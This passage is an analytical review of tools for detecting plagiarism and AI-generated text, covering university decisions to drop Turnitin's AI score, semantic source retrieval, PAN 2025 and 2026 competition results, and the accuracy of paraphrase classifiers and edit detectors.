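Weber-Wulff and colleagues also had evidence that the tools of the time were inaccurate. The group included Foltýnek, who had proposed a paraphrase classifier three years earlier. In the spring of 2023 they ran 54 English texts through 14 tools, including Turnitin's, for a total of 756 tests. Nine people each supplied six texts. Each person wrote one in English and one in another language, which a program then translated into English, and kept both off the internet so that no language model could have trained on them. ChatGPT produced the other four. The researchers left two of these unchanged, edited one by hand and put one through QuillBot, an online paraphrasing tool.

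| Kind of text | Correct verdicts, average of 14 tools |
|---|---|
| Written by a person in English | 94% |
| Written by a person, then machine-translated | 69% |
| ChatGPT, first set | 63% |
| ChatGPT, second set | 70% |
| ChatGPT, then edited by hand | 30% |
| ChatGPT, then reworded by QuillBot | 15% |

These percentages count a verdict as correct only if the tool reported more than 80% confidence or the equivalent in words. Turnitin did best, with 41 of the 54 texts right. On the QuillBot texts, the 14 tools gave 19 confidently correct verdicts out of 126, and 90 verdicts classified the text as human or probably human. Averaged over stricter and more lenient ways of counting, accuracy on those texts was 26%. GPTZero at least partly detected eight of the nine QuillBot texts, but it also flagged nine of the 18 human-written texts as suspect.

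The sample was small, with nine texts of each kind, one chatbot and one paraphrasing tool. It also left out human text reworded by a machine, which is what a paraphrase classifier is meant to detect. The test shows that rewording hides AI writing from AI-text detectors. A classifier trained to detect rewording might do better or worse on the same nine QuillBot texts, but the test did not include one.

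The accuracy figures are now out of date. In a 2026 test by Epoch AI, a research organisation, the detector Pangram flagged none of 495 human-written passages. Critics who rely on error rates have to revise their case with each generation of tools. The objection that nobody can check an individual score has held up much better because it does not depend on the error rate.

### Universities that switched detection off

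Vanderbilt University was early to disable Turnitin's AI detector, after months of testing. Digital Watch's *Universities stop using AI detection tools such as Turnitin* lists its reasons as doubts about reliability, possible false positives and too little information about how the tool works. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* describes the difference that matters most here, which is that teachers and students can click through a similarity report to a one-to-one comparison of the texts but can't do this with an AI score.

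More universities followed in 2025. The University of Waterloo in Canada ended AI detection that September. Its staff had found that the tool labelled some human writing as 100% AI-generated, and the university's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) also cites cost, bias against students whose first language is not English, and the 2023 test. The University of Cape Town stopped on 1 October in favour of teaching AI literacy and redesigning assessment, according to Nozulela's *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin’s AI Score* (2025). Curtin University in Australia chose 1 January 2026 as its end date, and its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) refers to "trust and clarity" rather than error rates. The University of the Free State in South Africa has also decided to stop because of concerns about accuracy and due process, according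 to Nova News' *UFS to stop AI detection software across all faculties*.

Washington State University gave the most detailed reasons for dropping its detector. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, calculates that a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 1,485 wrong flags among the 148,547 assessments that Turnitin analysed there in autumn 2024. That is the maximum at a 1% rate, because it assumes that students wrote every assessment without AI. Davis also objects that students cannot see the result before their instructor does, and reports that a third of the university's hearings over AI use cleared the student because the only evidence was a detector's result. The university kept Turnitin's plagiarism check. Teachers lost the detector mid-semester with very little warning, according to WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection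 Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

Some of the 2026 decisions were unrelated to accuracy. Arcadia University in the United States let its AI detection contract lapse in June because new terms would allow Turnitin to train AI on student papers, but it kept the originality check. The University of Southampton's *Announcement of moving away from Turnitin* gives the same reason for leaving the company entirely in 2026–27. The question remains open elsewhere. The University of Kentucky (2026) calls detectors controversial and warns that their efficacy can change within a semester as new models appear. Universities that keep a detector have little reason to announce it, so a list of cancellations cannot show how common they are.

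These universities were all deciding about AI-text detectors, but their complaint about missing evidence also applies to paraphrase classifiers. Washington State and Arcadia dropped the detector score and kept the program that shows a source, which is consistent with the view of researchers who want to improve the search for sources.

### How a search by meaning works

Source retrieval by meaning compares the content of passages, which rewording usually leaves intact. The program first splits each document into sentences or short paragraphs and records where each one begins, so that it can later show a person where to look.

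An embedding model, which is a type of transformer, then turns each passage into a vector. Training on pairs of sentences has adjusted its weights so that sentences with the same meaning get vectors that point in nearly the same direction. *Hierarchical Generative Plagiarism Detection Method* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses one model that produces 384 numbers per sentence and a second model for another assessment.

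The program measures how alike two passages are by cosine similarity, which divides the product of the two vectors by their lengths:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose each sentence's vector has three numbers instead of 384. A source sentence has the vector (3, 4, 0), its reworded version (4, 3, 0), and a sentence on another subject (0, 3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. The source and its reworded version score (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96, even though they might not share any run of five words. The source and the unrelated sentence score 12 / 25 = 0.48.

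Next the program has to find the nearest vectors in the collection. If the collection holds 100,000 papers of 200 sentences each, comparing one new sentence with all 20 million vectors takes nearly 8 billion multiplications. An index avoids most of this work. FAISS, the free software library that Su and colleagues use, can sort the stored vectors into clusters in advance, compare the new sentence with the centre of each cluster and search only the closest few. If there are 4,000 clusters of similar size and the program searches 20, it examines about 100,000 vectors instead of 20 million. However, it sometimes misses a good match just over the border of a cluster it skipped.

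Many systems add an older method, BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the suspect text and gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 100,000 papers, a word found in ten of them has a weight of roughly ln(100,000 / 10) = 9.2, and a word found in half of them only about 0.7. BM25 ignores word order, so it can still find the source of a thoroughly rewritten paragraph if the rewrite keeps a few technical terms.

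The last step is alignment. In the procedure of Su and colleagues, two sentences match if their similarity exceeds 0.35 in the first embedding model, 0.50 in the second or 0.55 in a comparison of weighted words. If a pair fails all three tests, a transformer that reads both sentences together decides. The program then joins matched pairs into a block if they come in the same order in both documents and are no more than five sentences apart. Examiners can also use the order condition, because two people who write about the same experiment will often make the same point but are less likely to make six points in the same sequence.

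### PAN 2025: reworded paragraphs

The best public evidence on these systems comes from PAN, a series of text forensics competitions whose organisers release data and score the programs that teams submit. Plagiarism detection was a main task from 2009 to 2015. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes the task's revival in response to language models. The organisers included Wahle, Ruas and Gipp, who had worked on the paraphrase classifier.

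The organisers took 100,000 arXiv papers and paired each with the paper closest to it in meaning. In three quarters of the pairs, they replaced between 20% and 100% of one paper's paragraphs with paragraphs from the other that a language model had reworded. The models were versions of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral. Most prompts asked for a paraphrase for a professional audience, but some demanded new sentence structures and as little overlap as possible. Another fifth of the pairs contained no plagiarism, and a model had only reworded some of the paper's own paragraphs. The organisers included these "altered" papers to discourage teams from submitting AI-text detectors, since using a language model in research is not necessarily misconduct. The final dataset contained 78,038 pairs, 7,904 of them for the test.

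The teams had to mark the plagiarised passages and their sources. The table gives recall and precision by length of text, on the new data and on an older PAN collection. (The overview's abstract dates that collection to 2015, while its results label it PAN12.)

| System | Recall, 2025 data | Precision, 2025 data | Recall, older data | Precision, older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq, an embedding model (organisers) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
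| Qwen2 embeddings (organisers) | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Llama embeddings (organisers) | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Word-sequence matcher from 2012 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Foshan University | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Yukino | 0.50 | 0.48 | not run | not run |
| Su and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Jrluo | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The matcher from 2012 found 8% of the reworded text. Linq found 82% using only the closest paragraph and a threshold, and it beat all four teams on the overall score. So searching by meaning recovers most of the text that LLM rewriting hides from matching, at least when the program already has the right source. Its precision is a problem, though, because 42% of the text Linq marked was not plagiarised.

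Many of these errors come from papers that share a subject. The organisers checked how often each system marked the altered paragraphs, where any mark is a false accusation. The Llama baseline marked them twice as often as real plagiarism, and Qwen2 also marked them more often. The organisers attribute this to their dataset, in which the two papers in each pair were already close in meaning. A real search has the same difficulty, because it retrieves the documents most like the suspect text.

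On the older data, recall fell from 57% to 3% for Foshan University's system, from 38% to 1% for Su and colleagues', and from 82% to 45% for Linq's. Linq's drop looks worse in PAN's combined score, plagdet, which fell from 0.61 to 0.17. Plagdet divides F1 by log₂(1 + g), where g is the average number of separate reports for each case found. Linq's F1 fell from about 0.68 to 0.55, but the system reported each older case in about eight pieces, so its F1 was divided by log₂(9), or about 3.2. An examiner could put the pieces back together. The organisers had expected some of the decline because their baselines compare whole paragraphs and the older plagiarism often consisted of shorter passages. They still conclude that none of the approaches is robust to a change of data, which is also the usual complaint about classifiers.

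### PAN 2026: papers that a model wrote from several sources

Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Overview of PAN 2026* that the 2025 task was unrealistic. Plagiarists rarely take a genuine paper and swap paragraphs into it, and simple embedding comparisons found the swapped paragraphs fairly easily. For 2026 the organisers had language models write whole papers from two to four real ones, and asked teams to find the sources among 100,000 scientific articles.

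Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, describe how they generated the competition's papers. A model merged the abstracts of two papers, shortened the result to about a third and then wrote a complete paper around it, with instructions to paraphrase and not to copy large chunks. The model then merged any further sources into the generated paper one at a time. Of 1,000 attempts with four models, 898 gave usable papers, and the organisers chose 200 of them for the competition.

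Six teams made 26 submissions, and four of the teams beat the BM25 baseline. The table shows the best run by three of these teams, with the organisers' baselines below. Recall at 10 is the share of true sources that appear in the first ten results. The reciprocal rank for a paper is 1 if the first true source is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, and the table gives the average over all papers. The last column, nDCG@10, is the organisers' main measure and is higher when the most heavily used sources are ranked near the top.

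| System | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 | Mean reciprocal rank | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLP | 0.854 | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.799 |
| ENGsTF | 0.671 | 0.840 | 0.908 | 0.642 |
| FosuAI | 0.630 | returned only 10 | 0.935 | 0.626 |
| BM25 | 0.577 | 0.782 | 0.832 | 0.553 |
| Linq embeddings | 0.445 | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.391 |
| Matching numbers | 0.170 | 0.220 | 0.321 | 0.184 |

Linq, the best system of 2025, did worse than BM25, a plain word-counting method. The organisers attribute this to the many specific terms in physics and computer science papers, which survive heavy paraphrasing and are ideal for BM25. The JLP team searched both a BM25 index and an index of embeddings, using every sentence of the suspect paper as a separate query, and added up the points that each source earned from its rank in the lists. The team also made 200 practice papers to tune the settings, and found that single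 sentences worked better than any longer passage.

Sources that the model merged early left fainter traces. On a paper with three sources, most teams typically found the last one merged and missed the other two. That would often be enough to open an inquiry, but it would understate how much the writer had taken.

The scores overstate how well the systems work, because the organisers used other language models to pick papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources, which left out many of the hardest cases. They also ran the programs they could on 543 papers made by a rougher method, in which one model received three papers in a single prompt and the output was not filtered. The best program found 80% of the sources in its first ten results, against 55% for BM25. This comparison excluded JLP's system because JLP had not supplied code. The organisers doubt that all 543 papers still contain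 enough source material to count as plagiarism. Even in the filtered set, one paper about digital health had supposedly come from articles on AI video production and computer vision, and no system found either article. The model seems to have made up the paper's content, leaving little source material to detect.

### When the source is not in the collection

Defenders of the classifier can reply that every source in the PAN tasks was in the collection because the organisers put it there. If a university's collection held 60% of sources and its search found 85% of those, it would find the source in 51% of cases, and a perfect search would raise that only to 60%. The classifier was meant for the remaining cases. Turnitin failed to match most of the thesis passages that Wahle and colleagues had copied word for word, which suggests that these can be a large share.

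The competition did not test this situation. Bevendorff and colleagues had planned to include authentic papers with no source in the collection, and to add medicine, the humanities and the social sciences, but the dataset the organisers built contained only plagiarised papers, all from arXiv. Teams returned up to 1,000 ranked articles for each paper, according to PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection 2026* (2026), and some article always ranks first, whether or not it is the source. The results therefore measure how well a system ranks its candidates, but not how often it would offer a plausible false source for an honest paper.

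Enlarging the collection would help, but part of the missing material is other students' work, and Southampton's and Arcadia's decisions show that universities care what a company does with it. The software still couldn't search books and theses that nobody has digitised.

A classifier can flag a passage whose source is missing from the database, but nobody can confirm the flag without finding that source. The flag is best used to prompt a wider search, such as through the course reading list, the library's books or a different database. If the search finds the original, the examiner no longer needs the score. If it finds nothing, the university has an unexplained score for a student who may have written every word. Bassett and colleagues' worry about bias also applies to the search, because a suspicious examiner who looks through enough texts on the same subject will find one that resembles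 the essay. Deciding in advance how much resemblance counts would help.

### What an examiner receives

The three kinds of software differ in what they give a person to examine, and they also treat some ordinary cases differently.

| | Text matching | Paraphrase classifier | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A source, with the shared wording highlighted | A probability for each passage | A ranked list of sources, with corresponding passages if the program aligns them |
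| What a person can check | Whether the wording matches and the writer cites the source | Only the passage itself | Whether content, order and details match, and whether the writer cites the source |
| A student has a machine polish an original draft | No match | Possible flag | No true source, though papers on the same subject may appear |
| A student rewords a source by hand | Partial match at best | Probably no flag | Possible match |
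| The source is not in the collection | No match | Possible flag | No match, or a misleading neighbour |

The row about polishing a draft probably matters most to universities that let students edit with AI, because the classifier may flag both honest students and plagiarists. Greiner-Petter and colleagues similarly argue in their 2026 overview that plagiarism detection should concentrate on uncredited reuse of ideas and text and cannot simply rely on AI classifiers.

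Aligned passages also let the accused student respond. For each match in the 2025 task, PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection* page required the starting point and length of the passage in both documents, so anyone can open the two files and compare them. A student can then reply that the essay cites the source two lines earlier, or that both texts summarise the same textbook. The Oxford e-Research Centre's *The question of AI detection* also distinguishes comparing a text with something that exists from relying on a statistical guess.

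That second reply is often true, which makes a match in meaning harder to judge than a copied sentence. Thousands of students explain natural selection every year in much the same order. Small details help to distinguish copying from writing on the same subject. The PAN organisers noticed that language models rarely change numbers when they paraphrase. Matching numbers did badly as a search method, but an unusual set of figures that recurs in two aligned passages is hard to explain as coincidence. So is a shared mistake in a reference, which Weber-Wulff recommends looking for. Someone who knows the subject has to find and weigh these details, which could take hours for a long essay with several possible sources.

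## Does detection carry over to new paraphrasing tools?

A university checking an essay does not know which paraphrasing tool the student used, if any, and Turnitin does not publish which tools its detector covers. A paraphrase classifier learns from the output of particular tools, so it can support text matching only if it also works on text from other tools. In 2022, Wahle and colleagues tested this by training their classifiers only on SpinBot text and running them on SpinnerChief text. They trained on one tool partly because most paraphrasing tools charge for use, which makes it expensive to collect training examples from many of them.

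### From one spinner to another

Every classifier did much worse on the new spinner. The table averages each model's scores over the arXiv, thesis and Wikipedia tests.

| Classifier | SpinBot | SpinnerChief, default | SpinnerChief, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 99.7% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| XLNet | 99.2% | 57.8% | 71.4% |
| BART | 99.7% | 57.1% | 66.0% |
| ALBERT | 98.4% | 55.1% | 64.0% |
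| RoBERTa | 98.7% | 50.8% | 61.1% |
| ELECTRA | 98.5% | 48.4% | 66.6% |
| BERT | 98.0% | 48.1% | 61.9% |
| DistilBERT | 98.5% | 40.2% | 48.5% |
| Best simpler method | 86.5% | 59.7% | 65.3% |

Longformer fell from above 99% on each SpinBot test to between 63% and 76% at SpinnerChief's default setting, and between 67% and 78% at the stronger one. At the default setting, the other seven transformers did worse on average than the simpler methods, which classify averaged word vectors. (That row has an advantage, because it takes the best combination for each test after the fact.)

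Some of these scores are worse than a coin toss would achieve, probably because the measure is mislabelled. Wahle and colleagues call it F1-micro, which equals accuracy in a test with two classes. The Wikipedia tests for both spinners each contained 39,261 original paragraphs, presumably the same ones, and DistilBERT misclassified at most 464 of them in the SpinBot test. Even if it had missed every SpinnerChief paragraph, its accuracy would have been 49%, but the paper gives 37%. That figure would make sense as F1-macro, the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, on which a program that never flags anything scores about 33%. A later paper by some of the same researchers labels a set of identical figures F1-macro.

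On that reading, DistilBERT flagged only about 4% of the lightly spun Wikipedia paragraphs. If Longformer made no more mistakes on the originals than before, it caught about 34% of the spun Wikipedia paragraphs and 56% of those from arXiv at the default setting, and 40% and 59% at the stronger setting. On these estimates, the new tool lowered Longformer's recall without making it flag more unaltered paragraphs. Missing a spun paragraph is less harmful than flagging an unaltered one, but a check that misses most cases adds little to plagiarism software.

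### Why heavier spinning is easier to detect

Detection improves in all nine rows of the table from SpinnerChief's default setting to its stronger one, which replaces about 50% more words. Wahle and colleagues suggest that the models may detect a paragraph more easily when more of its words have been replaced, or that SpinnerChief's stronger setting may happen to reword text more like SpinBot does. They could not decide between these explanations because neither company discloses its method.

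Both possibilities fit the arithmetic of the word-vector classifiers, in which spinning moves a paragraph's average vector by (k/N) × d, the share of words replaced times the average change per replaced word. The classifier has learned which direction SpinBot's substitutions push a paragraph. If SpinnerChief's substitutions push at an angle θ to that direction, only part of the movement helps:

useful movement = (k/N) × |d| × cos θ

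A higher replacement rate increases k/N. A closer resemblance to SpinBot reduces θ and so increases cos θ.

SpinBot replaces a similar share of words to SpinnerChief's stronger setting, yet Longformer averaged 99.7% on SpinBot and 73.4% on SpinnerChief, so the amount of rewording cannot fully explain the gap. Most of it must come from which words each tool chooses and how it places them. Longformer had evidently learned more about SpinBot in particular than about spun text in general. Wahle and colleagues suspect that it handled the unfamiliar tool better than the other models did because it combines nearby words with the whole passage and because its developers had trained it on more varied text. That is a guess, since the test included only one unfamiliar tool.

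In one example, SpinnerChief made only light changes to a passage from a thesis. It changed the opening of a sentence from "Most of activities" to "The majority of activities", and replaced "financial" with "economic" and "presented" with "illustrated". None of the new words is out of place. Turnitin and PlagScan both matched 0% of the passage, Longformer gave it a score of 64%, and the best simpler method gave it 50%. Plagiarism software and detection methods both failed on this passage, even though it came from an ordinary word spinner.

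Wahle and colleagues proposed treating the default-setting results as a lower bound for spinning tools a classifier has never seen. For language models, the scores were lower than that bound.

### The 2022 test with GPT-3

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022), in *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, used two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's T5, to reword the same kinds of source text. Each prompt contained an instruction to rephrase and some examples of human paraphrasing. The researchers selected the versions that kept the meaning while sharing as few words as possible with the original. They then tested readers, PlagScan and six models on these versions and, for comparison, on SpinnerChief text and text in which BERT had replaced about 15% of the words. The table gives the range of scores across arXiv papers, theses and Wikipedia, measured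 as accuracy for the readers and F1-macro for the rest.

| Detector | SpinnerChief text | BERT text | GPT-3 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 79–85% | 63–69% | 51–56% |
| PlagScan | 49–57% | 50–59% | 49–50% |
| Longformer | 67–78% | 65–70% | 51–55% |
| BERT | 57–65% | 75–83% | 51–53% |
| T5 | 80–83% | 78–85% | 60–63% |
| GPT-3 | 80–83% | 81–87% | 64–67% |

Readers averaged 53% on GPT-3's paraphrases, where guessing would give 50%. Odd wording, the clue that had helped people with spun text, was mostly gone. On a scale from 1 to 5, a second group of readers gave GPT-3's paraphrases 3.92 for clarity, against 3.98 for the originals and 2.52 for SpinnerChief. The difference was larger for fluency, 3.60 against 4.21 for the originals. (The paper's abstract gives GPT-3 a fluency of 4.2, which is the originals' score.)

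GPT-3 was the best detector of its own paraphrases, with scores from 64.4% to 66.5%. Wahle's thesis presents the higher figure as a success for language models because human readers scored only 55.7%. GPT-3 did beat the human readers, but a detector that gets about a third of its verdicts wrong is no use in a misconduct case. The researchers think GPT-3 did best because it had written the paraphrases, and they suggest T5's 60–63% as the realistic figure when the paraphrasing model is unknown. But GPT-3 also beat BERT at recognising BERT's own substitutions, so its advantage may come from its size.

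The SpinnerChief column makes the classifiers look slightly too good. The paper describes SpinnerChief's default setting, but Longformer's three scores and those of BERT, RoBERTa and the simpler method are identical to the earlier paper's scores at the stronger setting. In the earlier paper, Longformer scored between 63% and 76% at the default setting. The error does not affect the GPT-3 column.

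PlagScan's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. The researchers counted a passage as detected if PlagScan matched more than half of it. But a working matcher should also match the untouched originals, many of which come from the web, and those matches would be scored as errors. In the 2025 PAN competition, the old word-sequence matcher found very little of the reworded text, which is better evidence that LLM rewriting defeats text matching.

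GPT-3's paraphrases hid the source from the matcher without giving the classifier the extra clues that heavy spinning does. The classifier's recall on passages the matcher missed fell to about its false positive rate. If the matcher finds 10% of the reworded passages and a classifier at chance level flags 1% of everything, combined recall rises only to 10.9%. The classifier would then wrongly flag original passages at the same 1% rate at which it catches reworded passages that the matcher missed.

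GPT-3 is several generations old, so these scores reflect the language models of 2022. The detectors also had little preparation for LLM rewriting. Longformer was trained on SpinBot paraphrases and none by a language model, while GPT-3 and T5 had only a few examples in their prompts. The study shows that training on spinners does not carry over to language models, but it did not test whether a classifier trained on LLM rewriting could detect it.

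### AI-text detectors on reworded human text

Universities today mostly use AI-text detectors. In July 2026, Perrone and Romano tested whether these also catch human writing that a machine has reworded. They compared five detectors on their collection of human, AI and reworded texts, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human originals.

The two strongest detectors, FastDetectGPT and Binoculars, need no training examples. FastDetectGPT uses a language model to measure whether the words in a text are more probable than the alternatives the model would have chosen. Binoculars compares how improbable a text is under one language model with how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first. RADAR is a detector trained to handle paraphrasing attacks. BERT-Defense and RoBERTa-Defense are older trained models that serve as a baseline.

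| Detector | AI text | AI text, reworded by the same model | Human text, reworded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |
| RoBERTa-Defense | 1.9% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| BERT-Defense | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The numbers are recall at a 1% false positive rate. The last two detectors found hardly any AI text even before it was reworded, so their results don't help answer the question. For the other three, recall fell by 2 to 13 points when a model reworded AI text and by 55 to 78 points when it reworded human text. If a text matcher missed 200 copied passages that a language model had reworded, FastDetectGPT would flag about 62 of them at these rates, and Binoculars about 30.

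FastDetectGPT's results also show why the strict threshold matters. Perrone and Romano report a second measure, AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5. FastDetectGPT reached 0.874 on reworded human text, but it missed more than two thirds of those texts when the threshold allowed it to flag only 1% of human originals.

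A likely reason for the gap between the two kinds of rewording is that a language model writing from scratch tends to make probable choices about both what to say and how to say it. When it rewords a person's text, the person has already chosen the facts, names and order of points. The result is less predictable, and FastDetectGPT and Binoculars work by measuring predictability.

Perrone and Romano note that the models altered human texts much more than AI texts, with an edit distance of 0.60 against 0.35 on a scale where 0 means unchanged. The amount of rewording might therefore explain part of the gap, but evidence from another detector suggests that this imbalance works the other way. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tested how well a detector, CPD, could separate AI-written texts from 936 human drafts, some of them edited by an AI. With unedited drafts, CPD found 79% of the AI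 texts at a 5% false positive rate. The share fell to 69% when an AI had changed 20–40% of each draft, and to 52% when it had changed 60–80%. So the more an AI edits a human draft, the more the draft resembles AI text. The heavy rewording in Perrone and Romano's test should then have made the human texts easier to flag, but recall was low anyway.

Zha, Min and Shanu (2025) found the same asymmetry when they tested 11 detectors in *PADBen*. They conclude that detectors can recognise reworded AI text, which they call "plagiarism evasion", but fail on machine-reworded human text, which they call "authorship obfuscation". Copying a published article and running it through a language model would therefore count as authorship obfuscation, not plagiarism evasion.

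PADBen supports Perrone and Romano less directly than this suggests. RADAR, the best detector in the test, reached an AUROC of 0.909 in telling human originals from AI text that a model had paraphrased three times, and 0.748 in telling reworded human text from reworded AI text. But a machine had reworded both texts in the second comparison, so the detector had to work out where the content came from. The lowest figure that Zha and colleagues give for authorship obfuscation, 0.526, comes from a task with no human text, in which the detectors had to tell lightly paraphrased AI text from heavily paraphrased AI text.

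A paraphrase classifier must distinguish unaltered human text from machine-paraphrased human text, but none of PADBen's five tasks tests this. The closest task is to determine whether a person or a language model paraphrased a human text. RADAR scored 0.648 on that task with single sentences, which contain little evidence for any detector.

Perrone and Romano's own test has limits too. The source texts were not academic writing. The four language models had only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and a student today would probably use a much larger one. Most importantly, none of the five detectors had been trained on reworded human text. As with Longformer and GPT-3, the low scores could mean either that the signal is missing or that the detectors had not been trained to find it.

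### Detectors trained on edited human text

Several recent detectors have learned from such text. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate how much an AI has edited a passage, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) lists thresholds for the score, which class a text below 0.16 as human, one above 0.63 as AI-generated, and anything in between as AI-edited.

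*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to score individual words. For training, a program aligns a human text with an AI-edited version and labels every word in the edited version. Unchanged words get 0, inserted words get 1, and substituted words get a value between 0 and 1 that depends on how far their meaning in context is from that of the words they replaced. The trained detector needs only the text being checked. For each word, it predicts the probability q that an AI edited it and the strength m of the edit if so. The overall score is the average of q × m over all the words.

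This is close to what the 2022 paraphrase classifiers were meant to do, except that the training examples come from language models. The table compares the F1-macro scores with those of detectors that had no such training.

| Detector | Human text or any AI involvement | Human, AI-edited or AI-generated | Same three classes, emails | Same three classes, unfamiliar Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
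| MixDetect | 0.928 | 0.916 | 0.865 | 0.893 |
| EditLens | 0.921 | 0.881 | 0.674 | 0.860 |
| Binoculars | 0.566 | 0.418 | 0.468 | 0.576 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.557 | 0.414 | 0.447 | 0.592 |

In the first column, the two detectors trained on edited text perform far better than the two that were not. The column also includes fully AI-generated text, so it overstates how well they detect edited human text alone. Still, the gap is strong evidence that the earlier failures came largely from a lack of suitable training.

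Bao and colleagues also tested whether MixDetect reacts to human revision as well as AI editing, using 86 argumentative essays that each had a first draft, a second draft by the human writer and an AI-edited version. The average score was 0.01087 for the first drafts, 0.01089 for the human revisions and 0.594 for the AI-edited versions. The AI-edited version scored higher than both human versions in all 86 cases, but 86 essays are too few to establish a false positive rate of 1%.

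Bao and colleagues also tested MixDetect on Grammarly, a widely used writing assistant that was not in its training data. They used nearly 1,800 Grammarly edits released by Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. There are nine edits for each of 200 human texts, some of which come from collections of student writing. MixDetect's score rose after the edit in 99.5% of cases. But this compares each edited text with its original, which an examiner does not have. A small rise can leave an edited text well within the normal range for human writing, and Bao and colleagues note that light corrections such as "Fix any mistakes" changed the scores only slightly.

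This evidence does not include recall at a fixed false positive rate. Bao and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1-macro on a separate set of texts, without limiting false positives. If the errors were spread evenly over both classes, a score of 0.93 would mean that the detector flagged about 7% of human texts. The paper does not report the actual rate, which could be higher or lower.

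*SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector that classifies mathematical and scientific text as human, AI-polished or AI-generated. Its developers set a threshold that flags only 0.005% of human passages, or one in 20,000, in a pool they reserved for this purpose. They then tested the detector on peer reviews of scientific papers, including 915 that people had written and a language model had polished. It flagged 78.3% of the polished reviews as not purely human, and none of the unpolished human reviews.

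That recall is two and a half times FastDetectGPT's in Perrone and Romano's test, at a threshold 200 times stricter. The two results come from different texts, so they are not directly comparable. The 915 reviews also belong to a subset labelled "easy", and reviews are a narrow kind of writing. Even so, the result shows that a language model's rewording of human text can leave detectable traces, and it suggests that a classifier for LLM paraphrasing is feasible, at least for formal scientific prose.

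AI editing leaves different traces from the tortured phrases that spinners produce. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, "consequently" 21 times as often and "additionally" six times. These are ordinary words, so an examiner who checks the passage after detection will find nothing as obvious as "counterfeit consciousness". A detector can only use them by adding up many small differences in frequency. The study's 14 measures of style do not capture these differences, but EditLens can, because it takes the words themselves as input.

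### Which edited texts a detector should flag

Even if a detector can recognise human text that a machine has reworded, its developer must decide whether to report it. The SnapJudge demonstration currently merges the AI-polished class with the human one and reports only text it judges AI-generated. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* also counts its AI-edited drafts as human, so flagging one would be an error. By contrast, the training examples of machine text in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) include human texts that GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini or Grok had rewritten, polished, expanded or summarised.

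An AI-text detector that universities use against ghostwriting by chatbots can reasonably let polished drafts pass, to spare students who only wanted better English. But a plagiarism check would need to catch copied articles that a language model has reworded, and these pass too because they resemble polished human drafts. Part of the low recall on reworded human text therefore comes from what developers want their products to do, and a better model would not change it.

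One option is to report more categories. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues separate who created a text from who edited it, which gives four classes. They note that polished human text and disguised AI text often have different consequences under a policy. With such a detector, a university could learn that a text was probably written by a human and edited by a machine, but not whether that human was the student.

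### A new model or a new kind of writing

New language models appear every few months, so a classifier for LLM rewriting would constantly face unfamiliar ones. The evidence on how well detection carries over to them is fairly encouraging. In MixDetect's tests, the score for sorting texts into three classes fell from 0.916 to 0.893 on text from the Llama family, which was missing from the training data. EditLens's score fell from 0.881 to 0.860. Both losses are small compared with Longformer's between SpinBot and SpinnerChief.

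*Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports a similar result for AI text written from scratch. The researchers trained five transformers to recognise ChatGPT's answers to questions, then tested them on answers from five other models. RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993 on all five. Text from different language models apparently has more in common than text from different spinners, perhaps because developers train the models on similar text, while each spinner may have its own stock of synonyms. However, the test used small open models and involved no rewording.

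A new kind of writing caused more trouble than a new model. On a second collection of questions and answers, one of the five transformers, DeBERTa, fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, which is close to guessing, whichever model had written the answers. ELECTRA still scored 0.910 to 0.968. EditLens dropped from 0.881 to 0.674 on emails, ten times its drop on the unfamiliar Llama models, and MixDetect lost five points on emails. A university that wants to use such a detector on law essays or laboratory reports therefore has more reason to worry about whether the developer trained it on similar writing than about which chatbot its students use.

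Detection does not always carry over. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, cite a study in which Binoculars reached an AUROC of only 0.55 on one company's language model and at least 0.88 on several others. They argue that detectors are usually built around the text models produce from the most common and direct prompts, which is a small part of what the models can write. A detector's published score is therefore a poor guide to its performance on less typical text, and they recommend using detector results only as a reference.

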